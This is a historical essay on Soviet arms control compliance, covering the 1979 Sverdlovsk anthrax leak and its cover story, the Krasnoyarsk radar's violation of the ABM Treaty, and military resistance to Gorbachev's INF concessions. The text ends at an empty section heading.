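The first victims fell ill on 4 April. Doctors at Hospital No. 20 took the disease for pneumonia, but their patients died on respirators despite huge doses of medicine. In *Military Secret*, an article for a Moscow weekly, the journalist Natalya Zenova (1990) published the recollections of several of these doctors. One of them, N. Bezrukov, said the staff expected to catch the infection and stayed at the hospital so as not to take it home. The region's chief anesthesiologist, B. Zislin, asked the health department to find out whether the military was responsible. Half an hour later someone called back to say everything was fine with the military. Another doctor said the staff looked at a map and a chart of the winds and saw that the patients all came from the same place. When the doctors asked questions, officials politely advised them to keep quiet.

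Laboratory tests detected anthrax on 11 April. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes a large public health campaign. Medical teams visited patients' homes and gave their families antibiotics, fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and police shot stray dogs. Clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Posters warned against uninspected meat, and officials at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned it. Zenova found that the first patients at Hospital No. 20 had died on 9 April, four days before the local papers printed their first warnings about sick livestock.

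Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, said he and his colleagues understood at once that the meat story was "utter nonsense", because the pattern of cases pointed to a single airborne release. They still spent months seizing and testing meat. He recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that KGB officers took the medical records from his office. Romanenko was speaking about forty years later, but the doctors Zenova interviewed had reasoned similarly.

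### The tainted meat story

The first reports abroad came from Soviet emigres. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace them to a Russian-language publication in Frankfurt, which in October 1979 mentioned a germ accident. Early in 1980 it described an explosion at a secret installation and about a thousand deaths. On 17 March the US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation, while the members of the Convention were holding their first review conference in Geneva.

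The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied on 20 March, the day before the conference closed. The US State Department's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (1980) contains the embassy's translation. The ministry said people had caught intestinal anthrax by eating meat sold without veterinary inspection. It called the outbreak ordinary and irrelevant to the Convention, and accused the United States of trying to discredit the treaty during the review.

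Two articles in Soviet journals that year added some details but no death toll, and Soviet officials said very little for the next six years. They said more under Gorbachev. In August 1986, Soviet physicians briefed Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, in Moscow, and in September a Soviet official described the epidemic to the second review conference. In April 1988, Pyotr Burgasov, who had managed the response in 1979 as deputy health minister, and two other doctors lectured in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists.

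*The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) describes the Soviet account of the outbreak. According to that account, fodder was scarce that winter, and a plant at Aramil, 15 km from the city, sold a 29-ton batch of bone meal that its workers had not sterilized properly. Animals that ate it caught anthrax, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat privately. The account listed 96 cases, 79 of the intestinal form and 17 of the skin form, and 64 deaths.

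The visitors also offered explanations for the outbreak's odd features. They said almost no children fell ill because families saved meat for the adult who did the heaviest work and schools served only inspected meat. Almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at the ceramics factory, where the visitors said infected meat had been sold. Vladimir Nikiforov, who had run the special ward for the patients, showed color photographs of damaged intestines.

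Much of the detail supporting the official account was true. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, some sheep did die south of the city that April, and these doctors had treated the victims. Some of them may have believed the story. Olga Yampolskaya, one of Nikiforov's assistants, told American visitors in 1986 that she had not known the epidemic had any political significance until she attended the briefing for Meselson. She later co-wrote the study that disproved the official account.

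The Soviet government gave American officials a much shorter version in early 1987, a report of two and a half pages. In July 1988 the US State Department cable *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988) instructed the Moscow embassy to complain that private scientists were learning more than the US government.

### Why the suspicion stayed a suspicion

After the emigre reports appeared, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the spring of 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by Defense Minister Ustinov.

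In March 1980 an interagency panel concluded that an accident at the military facility had caused the outbreak. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* also argued that so many deaths implied more anthrax than any peaceful purpose would require, and found a "high probability" that the facility still had an active biological warfare program. The State Department dissented in part, accepting that the accident involved weapons stocks but finding too little evidence that the facility was then producing weapons.

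The Biological Weapons Convention allows anthrax bacteria for vaccine work, so to prove a violation the United States had to show that the laboratory held too much of the agent or held it for the wrong purpose. It inferred the amount from the number of deaths, but the estimates of deaths in its own documents ranged from 40 to 2,000.

Without inspectors, the United States depended on Soviet willingness to consult. Even under the procedure that the review conferences worked out, a member with a concern had to send its request to the three depositaries (The Trench, *Treaties are like roses*, 2022), one of which was the Soviet Union. Until the mid-1980s, Soviet officials would not concede that there was anything to consult about. They called the epidemic an internal health matter outside the Convention, according to Joshua Lederberg's memorandum *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet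 Compliance* (1986).

Greater Soviet openness did little to resolve American questions about the Sverdlovsk institute. In October 1987 the Soviet Union listed the institute in a declaration to the United Nations and stated that it held no pathogens. American diplomats asked where in the city the institute was. The Soviet government answered in August 1988 and corrected its answer in December. It also asked for information on every laboratory with a Pentagon contract for biological defense. The US State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention* (1989) shows that the Americans were still requesting clarification about the facility in May 1989.

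### The scientists who doubted the American account

In 1980 the CIA asked Meselson, a longtime opponent of biological weapons who had helped persuade Nixon to renounce them, to examine the Sverdlovsk evidence. Textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of about a week, but people in Sverdlovsk had kept falling ill for six weeks. Meselson saw this as a serious problem because a cloud of spores passes quickly, while bad meat can sit in a refrigerator, as he explained in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Government analysts explained the late cases by suggesting that people had first inhaled spores and later eaten meat from contaminated cattle. Meselson found no evidence of intestinal anthrax in the intelligence reports, which made him doubt their sources.

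The emigre accounts contained mistakes. They described an explosion, 30 to 40 new patients a day and army doctors taking over the hospital. The visiting Soviet physicians denied that the army had taken over, and the 1994 study found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical response. Donald Ellis, an American scientist who worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979, had noticed nothing unusual. Because the physicians could correct the Americans on points like these, their explanation that tainted meat had caused the outbreak was more convincing.

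Meselson repeatedly asked to visit Sverdlovsk. One of the people he asked was Kirill Dumayev, whom he remembers as the chemistry specialist on the Military-Industrial Commission. Dumayev said "Why not?" but backed out after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Later an assistant to the health minister wrote that he had gone to Sverdlovsk himself, to save Meselson the trouble, and that there was nothing there.

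Lederberg came to share Meselson's doubts in October 1986, when he and other American scientists met Nikiforov and Yampolskaya in Moscow. They met at the institute of Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who had proposed the expanded weapons program, though Ovchinnikov was away. Lederberg (1986) wrote in his notes that he had "very little doubt" that the two doctors were describing an epidemic of intestinal anthrax from personal experience. Later that month, in *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance*, he called the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and advised the United States to stop citing the epidemic as evidence. But he did not want to drop the wider accusation, and he thought that arguing about the epidemic distracted from the important question of what the military did inside Compound 19. Lederberg was wrong to believe the Soviet explanation that meat had caused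 the epidemic, but his advice to concentrate on the compound was sound.

The doubters had another good reason for mistrust, because the Reagan administration usually presented Sverdlovsk together with "yellow rain", a toxin that Soviet allies had supposedly used in Southeast Asia. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 public booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, listed both the weapons program and the alleged toxin use as violations of the same treaty. The yellow rain samples turned out to be bee droppings full of pollen. An editorial printed with Meselson's 1988 article criticized the government for repeating both charges every year without addressing the evidence against them. The criticism was fair for yellow rain and justified a closer look at the Sverdlovsk evidence, but it did not support the meat story.

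Meselson endorsed the Soviet account more strongly than caution warranted. In 1988 he called it plausible and wrote that more documents from Moscow might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He has since said that he was only reporting what the Russians told him and had no strong belief either way, but what he wrote at the time was stronger than that. He had also noticed in 1980 that four of the villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, which he thought a highway might explain.

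### Yeltsin's admission

In January 1990, Soviet ministries quarreled over what to admit about the biological program. In August of that year, Zenova's article called for a parliamentary inquiry. The head of the Sverdlovsk institute still denied everything. The official position changed only under Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George Bush that an accident at a biological weapons installation had caused the outbreak. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause".

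In the same interview, Yeltsin said that he had gone to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, about the weapons work in Sverdlovsk. By his account, Andropov telephoned Ustinov and ordered him to scrap the production facilities, but the military moved the laboratories to another region. Meselson recalls that Yeltsin's book gives a different version, in which Andropov never got back to Yeltsin. Asked why he had kept quiet for so long, Yeltsin said that nobody had asked him.

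Yeltsin had political reasons to blame the old regime, and he gave no further details. Within months the chairman of his own disarmament committee said he doubted the infection had come from the military facility. The admission was important, but outsiders still needed evidence they could check.

### The 1994 study

Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the researchers had to reconstruct the epidemic from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, an anthropologist married to Meselson, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their relatives. The team also copied names from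 gravestones and collected hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Local pathologists had saved tissue from the victims, and Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, reported the pathologists' evidence that these victims had inhaled the spores.

The researchers identified 77 patients, 66 who died and 11 who survived. They knew where 66 of the 77 lived and worked, and estimated where each had been during the day in the first week of April. They placed 57 in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Of the other six, three had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

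Five victims who lived and worked outside the area made it possible to date the release. They had attended reserve training at Compound 32, and one family had a diary showing that the classes began on Monday, 2 April. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of the day. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of readings showed wind from that direction.

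Livestock died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant 50 km from the compound. The first confirmed animal losses came on 5 April. For the official account to be true, bad meat would have had to reach people and animals along the path of one day's wind. A highway might explain the row of villages and a meat stall might explain the sick factory workers, but neither would explain why both lay along that path. The study also answered Meselson's old objection about timing. Experiments on monkeys had shown that inhaled spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, so a single release could account for the late cases.

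"This is definitive proof," Meselson said in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994) reported more cautiously that the finding raised the possibility of a treaty violation. The study proved where the anthrax came from and the day it was released, but the researchers said they still did not know what work was under way at the compound or what had caused the release. They also thought the amount released was much smaller than American agencies had estimated, so the work could have been defensive. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, said he and other experts "hooted" at the figure.

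The evidence that the work was illegal comes from people with inside knowledge. Alibek, the Biopreparat defector, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Others from the program told investigators that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent. In a 1992 documentary, a retired counterintelligence officer gave a similar explanation based on tapped telephone calls from the laboratory. Together with Yeltsin's admission, this is strong evidence of a violation, though no outside inspector ever saw the production line in operation. The cause of the epidemic could not by itself settle whether the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, although both sides in the American debate of the 1980s tended to argue as if it would. An accident at a vaccine laboratory could have killed people without any violation, and a weapons plant could have operated next to a genuine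 outbreak from bad meat.

### The strain

Most of the victims were men, many of them around forty, which had frightened the doctors. Bezrukov told Zenova that genetic engineers must have designed a microbe to strike people of fighting age. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) tested that kind of suspicion in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, using preserved tissue from two victims. They pieced together the genome of the anthrax bacterium and compared it with 193 others. Its closest relatives were two vaccine strains from Asia, one of them Russian. It looked like an ordinary natural strain, and the researchers found no sign of genetic engineering. This fits Leitenberg's finding that the Soviet military stocked older, unmodified microbes, though it does not show what the anthrax was for.

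The Russian military went back to denying the accident. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official in the defense ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, said that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax, too many for a single military release. Sahl and colleagues found no mixture of strains in their specimens from two victims, but earlier tests had not found one in those victims either, so the result is little evidence about the others. Yevstigneyev also said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the Russian government's own list of the dead includes five people who lived in Compound 19.

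## The Krasnoyarsk radar, a treaty violation that was admitted and dismantled

In the 1980s American officials had a much stronger case against a radar in Siberia than against the laboratory in Sverdlovsk. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed the radar's two large buildings under construction north of the city of Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow them. For years the Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it violated the treaty, and the government had it torn down.

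### The rule about early-warning radars

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in May 1972, a month after the Biological Weapons Convention. It allowed each country only a token defense against long-range missiles, on the theory that a country able to shoot down missiles would provoke its rival into building more. Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert, wrote in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that both governments had to accept vulnerability before they could agree to deep cuts in offensive missiles.

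Radars were difficult to regulate. Both countries wanted early-warning radars, which detect an attack in time for a response, and the treaty allowed them. But a similar radar can also track warheads and direct interceptors toward them as part of a missile defense. Large radars take years to build, so a country planning to break out of the treaty would have to start with them.

The negotiators dealt with this by restricting where the radars could be built. Article VI(b), in the text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, bans new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A coastal radar facing the sea can detect approaching warheads, but they soon pass over it on their way to targets inland. An inland radar facing across the country's own territory can track them for longer. The Federation of American Scientists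 says the rule was meant to keep these radars from helping to defend places in the interior.

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, points out that an agreed statement attached to the treaty made one exception. Either country could put large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, inside its territory if they tracked objects in space. The same radar can also give early warning of missiles, so the exception was an obvious basis for a cover story.

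### Choosing the site

By January 1979 the Soviet Union had a network of older early-warning radars, and that September the government approved a plan to build a series of larger ones, called Daryal. One was meant to close a gap in the northeast, where no existing radar would detect missiles launched from American submarines in the Pacific. The planners put it at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk.

The Soviets had legal alternatives to Krasnoyarsk. One was Noril'sk, in the Arctic, but the weather there was harsh and, according to Krepon, there was no infrastructure to support construction. The radar's developers had also recommended Yakutsk. The Krasnoyarsk region, however, had railways and electric power, and a single radar there could do the work of two nearer the edge of the country.

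The best account of the decision is in *The Big Five* (1995) by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who had both worked on Soviet arms control policy. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk, they write that Defense Minister Ustinov and the General Staff settled a long internal debate in favor of Krasnoyarsk, and that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". Ustinov had also chaired the Big Five commission, so he was one of the officials responsible for the treaty when he overruled the objection based on it. Few people in the government could have overruled him.

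Savel'yev and Detinov had some reason to prefer an innocent explanation, since a government that breaks a treaty to save money looks better than one preparing to fight a nuclear war. CIA analysts, who had no such motive, reached the same conclusion in an internal report of June 1986, described by Hoffman (2010) in *The Glasnost tours*. They wrote that the radar would close the gap in early warning and that its builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transportation. The CIA kept the report classified until 2000.

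The same account also says that nobody could have imagined the political trouble that followed. This is harder to accept, because the government classified the radar as a space-surveillance station, so somebody had noticed the legal problem and prepared an answer. The officials misjudged how badly that answer would work.

### What the satellite pictures showed

The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report named after a nearby settlement, gives measurements that American analysts took from the pictures. The radar was about 760 km from the nearest border and faced northeast, across eastern Siberia. Its transmitter was 37 meters high, and its receiver, 840 meters away, would probably reach 86 meters. The analysts estimated that construction had gone unnoticed for two to two and a half years, despite the size of the project.

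They could also infer its purpose from the tilt and direction of its antennas. The antennas were tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars. An older Soviet radar that did track satellites had antennas at four angles, from 20 to 80 degrees, which together covered the sky. The Krasnoyarsk radar also faced the wrong direction for tracking satellites. In 1985, The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* described it as ideally placed to fill the last gap in early warning but "not very useful for tracking satellites".

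In January 1984 the White House accused the Soviet Union of violating several arms control agreements. Kaplan (1985), in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, called the Krasnoyarsk radar the most serious of the alleged violations. Officials disagreed about its significance. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) quoted Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, as saying that such radars were the foundation of any nationwide missile defense. CIA officials thought it could provide early warning, though its data might also feed a defensive system. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called the radar an isolated case that the two governments could settle by negotiation.

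Hardly anyone in Washington defended the Soviet explanation. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, rejected the explanation in print, as did Robert McNamara and George Kennan. Paul Warnke told Congress more than once that the radar was a violation. All four supported arms control. Far more American experts had supported the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk.

### The argument in Moscow

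Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, when the radar was partly built. He wanted to stop President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defenses based partly in space, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was the main legal obstacle to it. Yuri Nazarkin, a Soviet arms negotiator, recalls in a 2024 work from the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, that his government insisted on observing the treaty exactly "as it was signed". The Soviets offered to reduce their strategic weapons if both countries promised not to withdraw from the treaty for 15 to 20 years. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, they shortened the period to ten years.

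The Americans offered five years, and another five if both countries got rid of all their ballistic missiles by the end. The Soviet Union refused because it had no air bases near the United States and would have been at a disadvantage in bombers. Throughout these talks, Soviet diplomats demanded strict compliance with a treaty that their own government was breaking.

Some Soviet officials knew that the radar violated the treaty. After Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, raised the radar in a speech, Vitalii Kataev of the Defense Industry Department prepared a reference note dated 24 December 1986. In it, he acknowledged that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward (Katayev, 1986, in the translators' spelling). He added that the Soviet side had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space, and that the Americans disputed this.

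In February 1987 the Central Committee rejected a proposal by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov to show Americans a laser test range at Sary Shagan, after its staff warned that visitors would notice how old the equipment was. In early September, however, Velikhov brought members of Congress, journalists and the American scientist Thomas Cochran to the Krasnoyarsk radar, where they took more than a thousand photographs and an hour of video without interference. The visitors concluded that the radar was probably not meant to direct a missile defense. According to Asia Times, they also concluded that it violated the letter of the treaty though not the spirit. Their findings helped the Soviet Union against the most alarming American charge, but also showed that the dispute was not a misunderstanding that inspection would clear up.

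On 23 October 1987, Gorbachev told the US secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing less than dismantlement.

A month later, six senior officials sent the leadership a memorandum on how to respond. The National Security Archive's translation is titled *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. The signers were Shevardnadze; Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defense industry; Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov; KGB head Viktor Chebrikov; Yuri Maslyukov of the Military-Industrial Commission; and Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador in Washington.

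The officials justified holding out by pointing to American radars outside American territory. The United States had put a new phased-array radar into service at Thule in Greenland and begun building another at Fylingdales in Britain. The Americans replied that they were modernizing existing radars at those sites. The Soviet complaint had some basis, since Article VI(b) restricted new early-warning radars to a country's own periphery, but an American violation would not have made the Siberian radar legal. The officials hoped both governments would agree to mothball the disputed radars and drop their complaints. They suggested extending the construction freeze if the Americans stopped work in Britain, and recommended avoiding the other American accusations at the coming summit.

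They also wrote that, as "a measure of last resort", the Soviet Union could offer to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the treaty. So by November 1987 the defense minister and the chief coordinator of weapons production had signed a paper that included the option of giving up the radar. They treated it as something to bargain with and did not argue that the country needed it for its defense.

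### The American refusal to trade

The Soviet Union publicly offered this last resort eight months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that on 19 July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, said the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar in a way the Americans could verify if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years.

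The Americans saw no reason to offer anything in return for the removal of an illegal radar. They were debating whether to go further and declare a "material breach", which in international law means breaking a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. An internal White House paper in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* set out the question for the treaty's five-year review. Such a declaration could have given the United States legal grounds to abandon the treaty. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed it, but the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the heads of the CIA and the arms control agency were willing to back an ultimatum that the United States would declare a material breach unless the Soviets demolished both buildings.

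The review meeting in Geneva ended on 31 August with the Soviet delegation still refusing to dismantle the radar on American terms. The US government then declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* criticized the Soviet offer to remove only the electronics, because the radar's location violated the treaty with or without them. It also argued, sensibly, that the Soviet government should have asked for an exception before building anything.

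In September, Gorbachev suggested turning the site into a center for international cooperation in space. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Shevardnadze repeating the idea to the Americans, who were not interested. When Gorbachev said in December that the radar was being "dismantled", Vice President George Bush, the president-elect, asked whether this was new. White House officials told him it did not appear to be, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

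### Admission and demolition

In September 1989, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the installation, and he no longer insisted on a ten-year promise in return. He acknowledged that it was an early-warning radar and said its builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money.

Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament on 23 October 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* quoted him as saying that while the Soviet Union fought to preserve the treaty, it had been building a station the size of the Egyptian pyramids that was "an open violation". In the same speech, excerpted in *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (Shevardnadze, 1989), he said the invasion of Afghanistan had broken Soviet law as well as international norms.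 He presented both as mistakes that a more open government was now correcting.

Shevardnadze was less candid in the speech when he said that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth about the station. Hoffman calls this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum of November 1987. The memorandum does not openly admit a violation, so his signature does not quite prove that he knew. But Kataev had written down the admission eleven months earlier, and it is hard to believe that the foreign minister discussed dismantling the radar without asking whether the Americans were right. Bargaining explains the four-year delay better than ignorance does.

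Some Soviet citizens disliked the demolition. In January 1991 the editors of a Soviet publication said they had received more than a hundred letters about it, according to a translation at The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. One reader who had worked with radars for many years asked what had frightened the Americans so much that Soviet politicians had no choice but to destroy the radar. Russia eventually filled the gap with a new early-warning radar at Yeniseysk, which began operations in December 2017 (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2017), fifteen years after the United States withdrew from the treaty.

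### Why the radar was costly to keep

The treaty restricted where a radar could stand and which way it could face, and a satellite could photograph both. The Soviet Union could dispute the building's purpose but could not hide it or finish it without the Americans watching. Detection was still not immediate, and more than six years passed between the discovery and Shevardnadze's speech admitting the violation. But the United States never had to drop the accusation for lack of evidence.

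The radar was also a single installation, so the Americans could say exactly what they wanted removed and check that it was gone. Giving it up did not threaten the rest of the early-warning program. Podvig writes that similar radars at Pechora and Gabala had gone into operation in 1984 and 1985, and that work on others continued. He also thinks the gap in radar coverage in the northeast was not a serious danger, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and could not destroy Soviet missiles in a surprise attack. The General Staff had helped choose the site to save money, but it had no strong military reason to insist on keeping the radar.

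Above all, the radar stood in the way of two things Gorbachev wanted, a treaty reducing strategic weapons and a firm American commitment to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It gave American supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative an argument that the Soviet Union was already cheating, and it let the US government refuse new agreements without seeming unreasonable. The United States could wait, while after October 1987 the Soviet Union was holding up its own arms control policy for an unfinished radar that could not detect missiles.

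## Military resistance to Gorbachev's cuts in missiles and conventional forces

When the Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar, its armed forces lost one unfinished installation. In the same years, Gorbachev asked them to destroy modern missiles already in service, pull divisions out of Eastern Europe and cut half a million troops. The officers who objected fell out with him over concessions he made without involving them or without getting much in return, not over arms control in general. Some of them had written the proposal that opened the way to the missile treaty.

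### The General Staff's disarmament plan

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages. The United States and the Soviet Union would first halve their strategic weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and every nuclear power would scrap its short-range battlefield weapons. They would all eliminate their remaining nuclear weapons in a last stage starting in 1995.

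Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the 1986 nuclear abolition plan to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff since 1984, rather than to Gorbachev's reformist advisers. In the spring of 1985, Akhromeyev told Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, that he and a few General Staff experts were secretly drafting it. They had a text by midsummer but waited until the leadership might accept it. At the end of December, Akhromeyev showed it to the defense minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, and General Nikolai Chervov took it to Gorbachev, who was on vacation in Crimea.

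The General Staff had military reasons for wanting nuclear weapons out of Europe. Soviet war plans assumed that armies could advance 150 km a day, but staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not advance even 50 km a day across a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation sickness. Without nuclear weapons, the larger Soviet conventional forces would count for more. The officers also wanted the Pershing II removed, an American missile deployed in Europe since late 1983. They thought it could destroy the Soviet leadership almost without warning, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple".

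Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet general and arms control expert, wrote that if the Americans accepted the abolition plan, Akhromeyev expected the Soviet Union to make full use of its conventional advantage. Andrei Grachev, who was Gorbachev's spokesman, said the drafters thought there was almost no chance the Americans would accept, and that Gorbachev adopted the plan partly to "trap" his own military into supporting deep cuts. Both men wrote long after the event and from opposite sides of the quarrel, and the General Staff's archives are still closed, but their accounts are compatible. The officers could propose abolition because they did not expect to carry it out, and once they had proposed it, they could hardly reject smaller cuts on principle.

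At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Akhromeyev led the Soviet side of the working group on arms control. The negotiator Yuri Nazarkin, in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, credits the group with outlining the later treaty on strategic weapons. The Ministry of Defense agreed at Reykjavik to give up intermediate-range missiles in Europe, but only as part of a package with limits on strategic weapons and on Reagan's missile defense plan. In February 1987 Gorbachev broke up the package. His adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev had argued that he needed a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles soon if he hoped to sign one on strategic weapons while Reagan was still president. Many officers thought Gorbachev was giving in to the Americans, but at first none opposed him openly.

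### The Oka missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet military was proud of its new Oka missile, which NATO called the SS-23. The Oka had flown only 400 km in tests, so by that measure the treaty did not cover it.

Secretary of State Shultz wanted the Oka included in the treaty. In Moscow in April 1987, he told Gorbachev that if the Soviet Union kept the missile, the United States would have to deploy similar ones in Europe. Shevardnadze agreed in principle on 13 April to count shorter-range missiles, and Gorbachev confirmed the concession the next day.

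Marshal Akhromeyev normally attended such meetings, but according to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze deliberately invited him only to the later part of this one, when the discussion had moved on to strategic weapons. Nobody told him what they had conceded. The next day's press reports made it look as if he had been there throughout. Shevardnadze later wrote in his memoirs that Akhromeyev had sat beside Gorbachev during the talks on these missiles, but the transcripts show that he was absent.

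Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". Officers tried to reopen the question all summer and fall, and Akhromeyev recalled that the leadership threatened party discipline against those who criticized the decision at party meetings. The military leadership accepted the concession only after six months of pressure, and some officials never signed the agreed position. In late December, after the treaty was signed, officers in the General Staff's legal and treaty department held a party meeting to complain about how the leadership had negotiated it.

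The military's complaint about the procedure was fair, but its argument about the missile was weaker than it looked. On 16 October 1987 the Big Five, the Politburo's arms control commission, met to discuss the treaty, and Akhromeyev presented the items on the Oka. A reference paper for the meeting, preserved among Kataev's documents, put the missile's actual range at up to 600 km with a modification called the Oka-U. The paper advised against telling the Americans this. It proposed to keep describing the Oka as a 400-km missile and, since the Soviet Union was giving it up anyway, to extend the treaty down to 400 km so that it would also cover the Lance-2, a planned American missile. The Americans kept the 500-km limit.

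The paper shows that senior officers knew the Oka's design could exceed the limit while they were complaining that Gorbachev had surrendered a missile the treaty did not cover, though it does not prove that the Okas already in service could fly 600 km, because that range depended on the modification. Shultz's demand therefore had a better technical basis than Soviet officers admitted. Akhromeyev, who supported the treaty, also presented a proposal to mislead the other party about a weapon's range.

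### The Rust flight and the new defense minister

On 28 May 1987 a West German amateur pilot named Mathias Rust flew a single-engine Cessna through hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss the head of the air defense forces and retire Defense Minister Sokolov, whom he replaced with General Dmitri Yazov. The CIA's secret October 1987 assessment, *Gorbachev and the Military*, described Yazov as politically indebted to Gorbachev and concluded that the dismissals had probably cowed most senior officers.

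Rust's flight gave Gorbachev an opportunity, but his conflict with the military was older. *Relations between M.S. Gorbachev and the Soviet High Command, 1985–1991* (Sotnikov, 2025), a Russian-language dissertation at Moscow State University, cites V. D. Pervakov's conclusion that the flight was the occasion for the clash, not its cause. The timing supports this, since Gorbachev had made the Oka concession only six weeks before the flight.

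Gorbachev had been reducing the military's influence since he took office. He kept senior officers out of the funeral of his predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, and did not give Sokolov the full Politburo membership that the two previous defense ministers had held. In July 1985 he reportedly told the high command that the party ran the military, not the other way around. He also ended the armed forces' monopoly on expert advice, which was less visible but mattered most for arms control. He brought in civilian advisers and set up a new arms control section in the party's International Department, under a senior military specialist, to check what the Ministry of Defense told him.

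### Destruction and inspection

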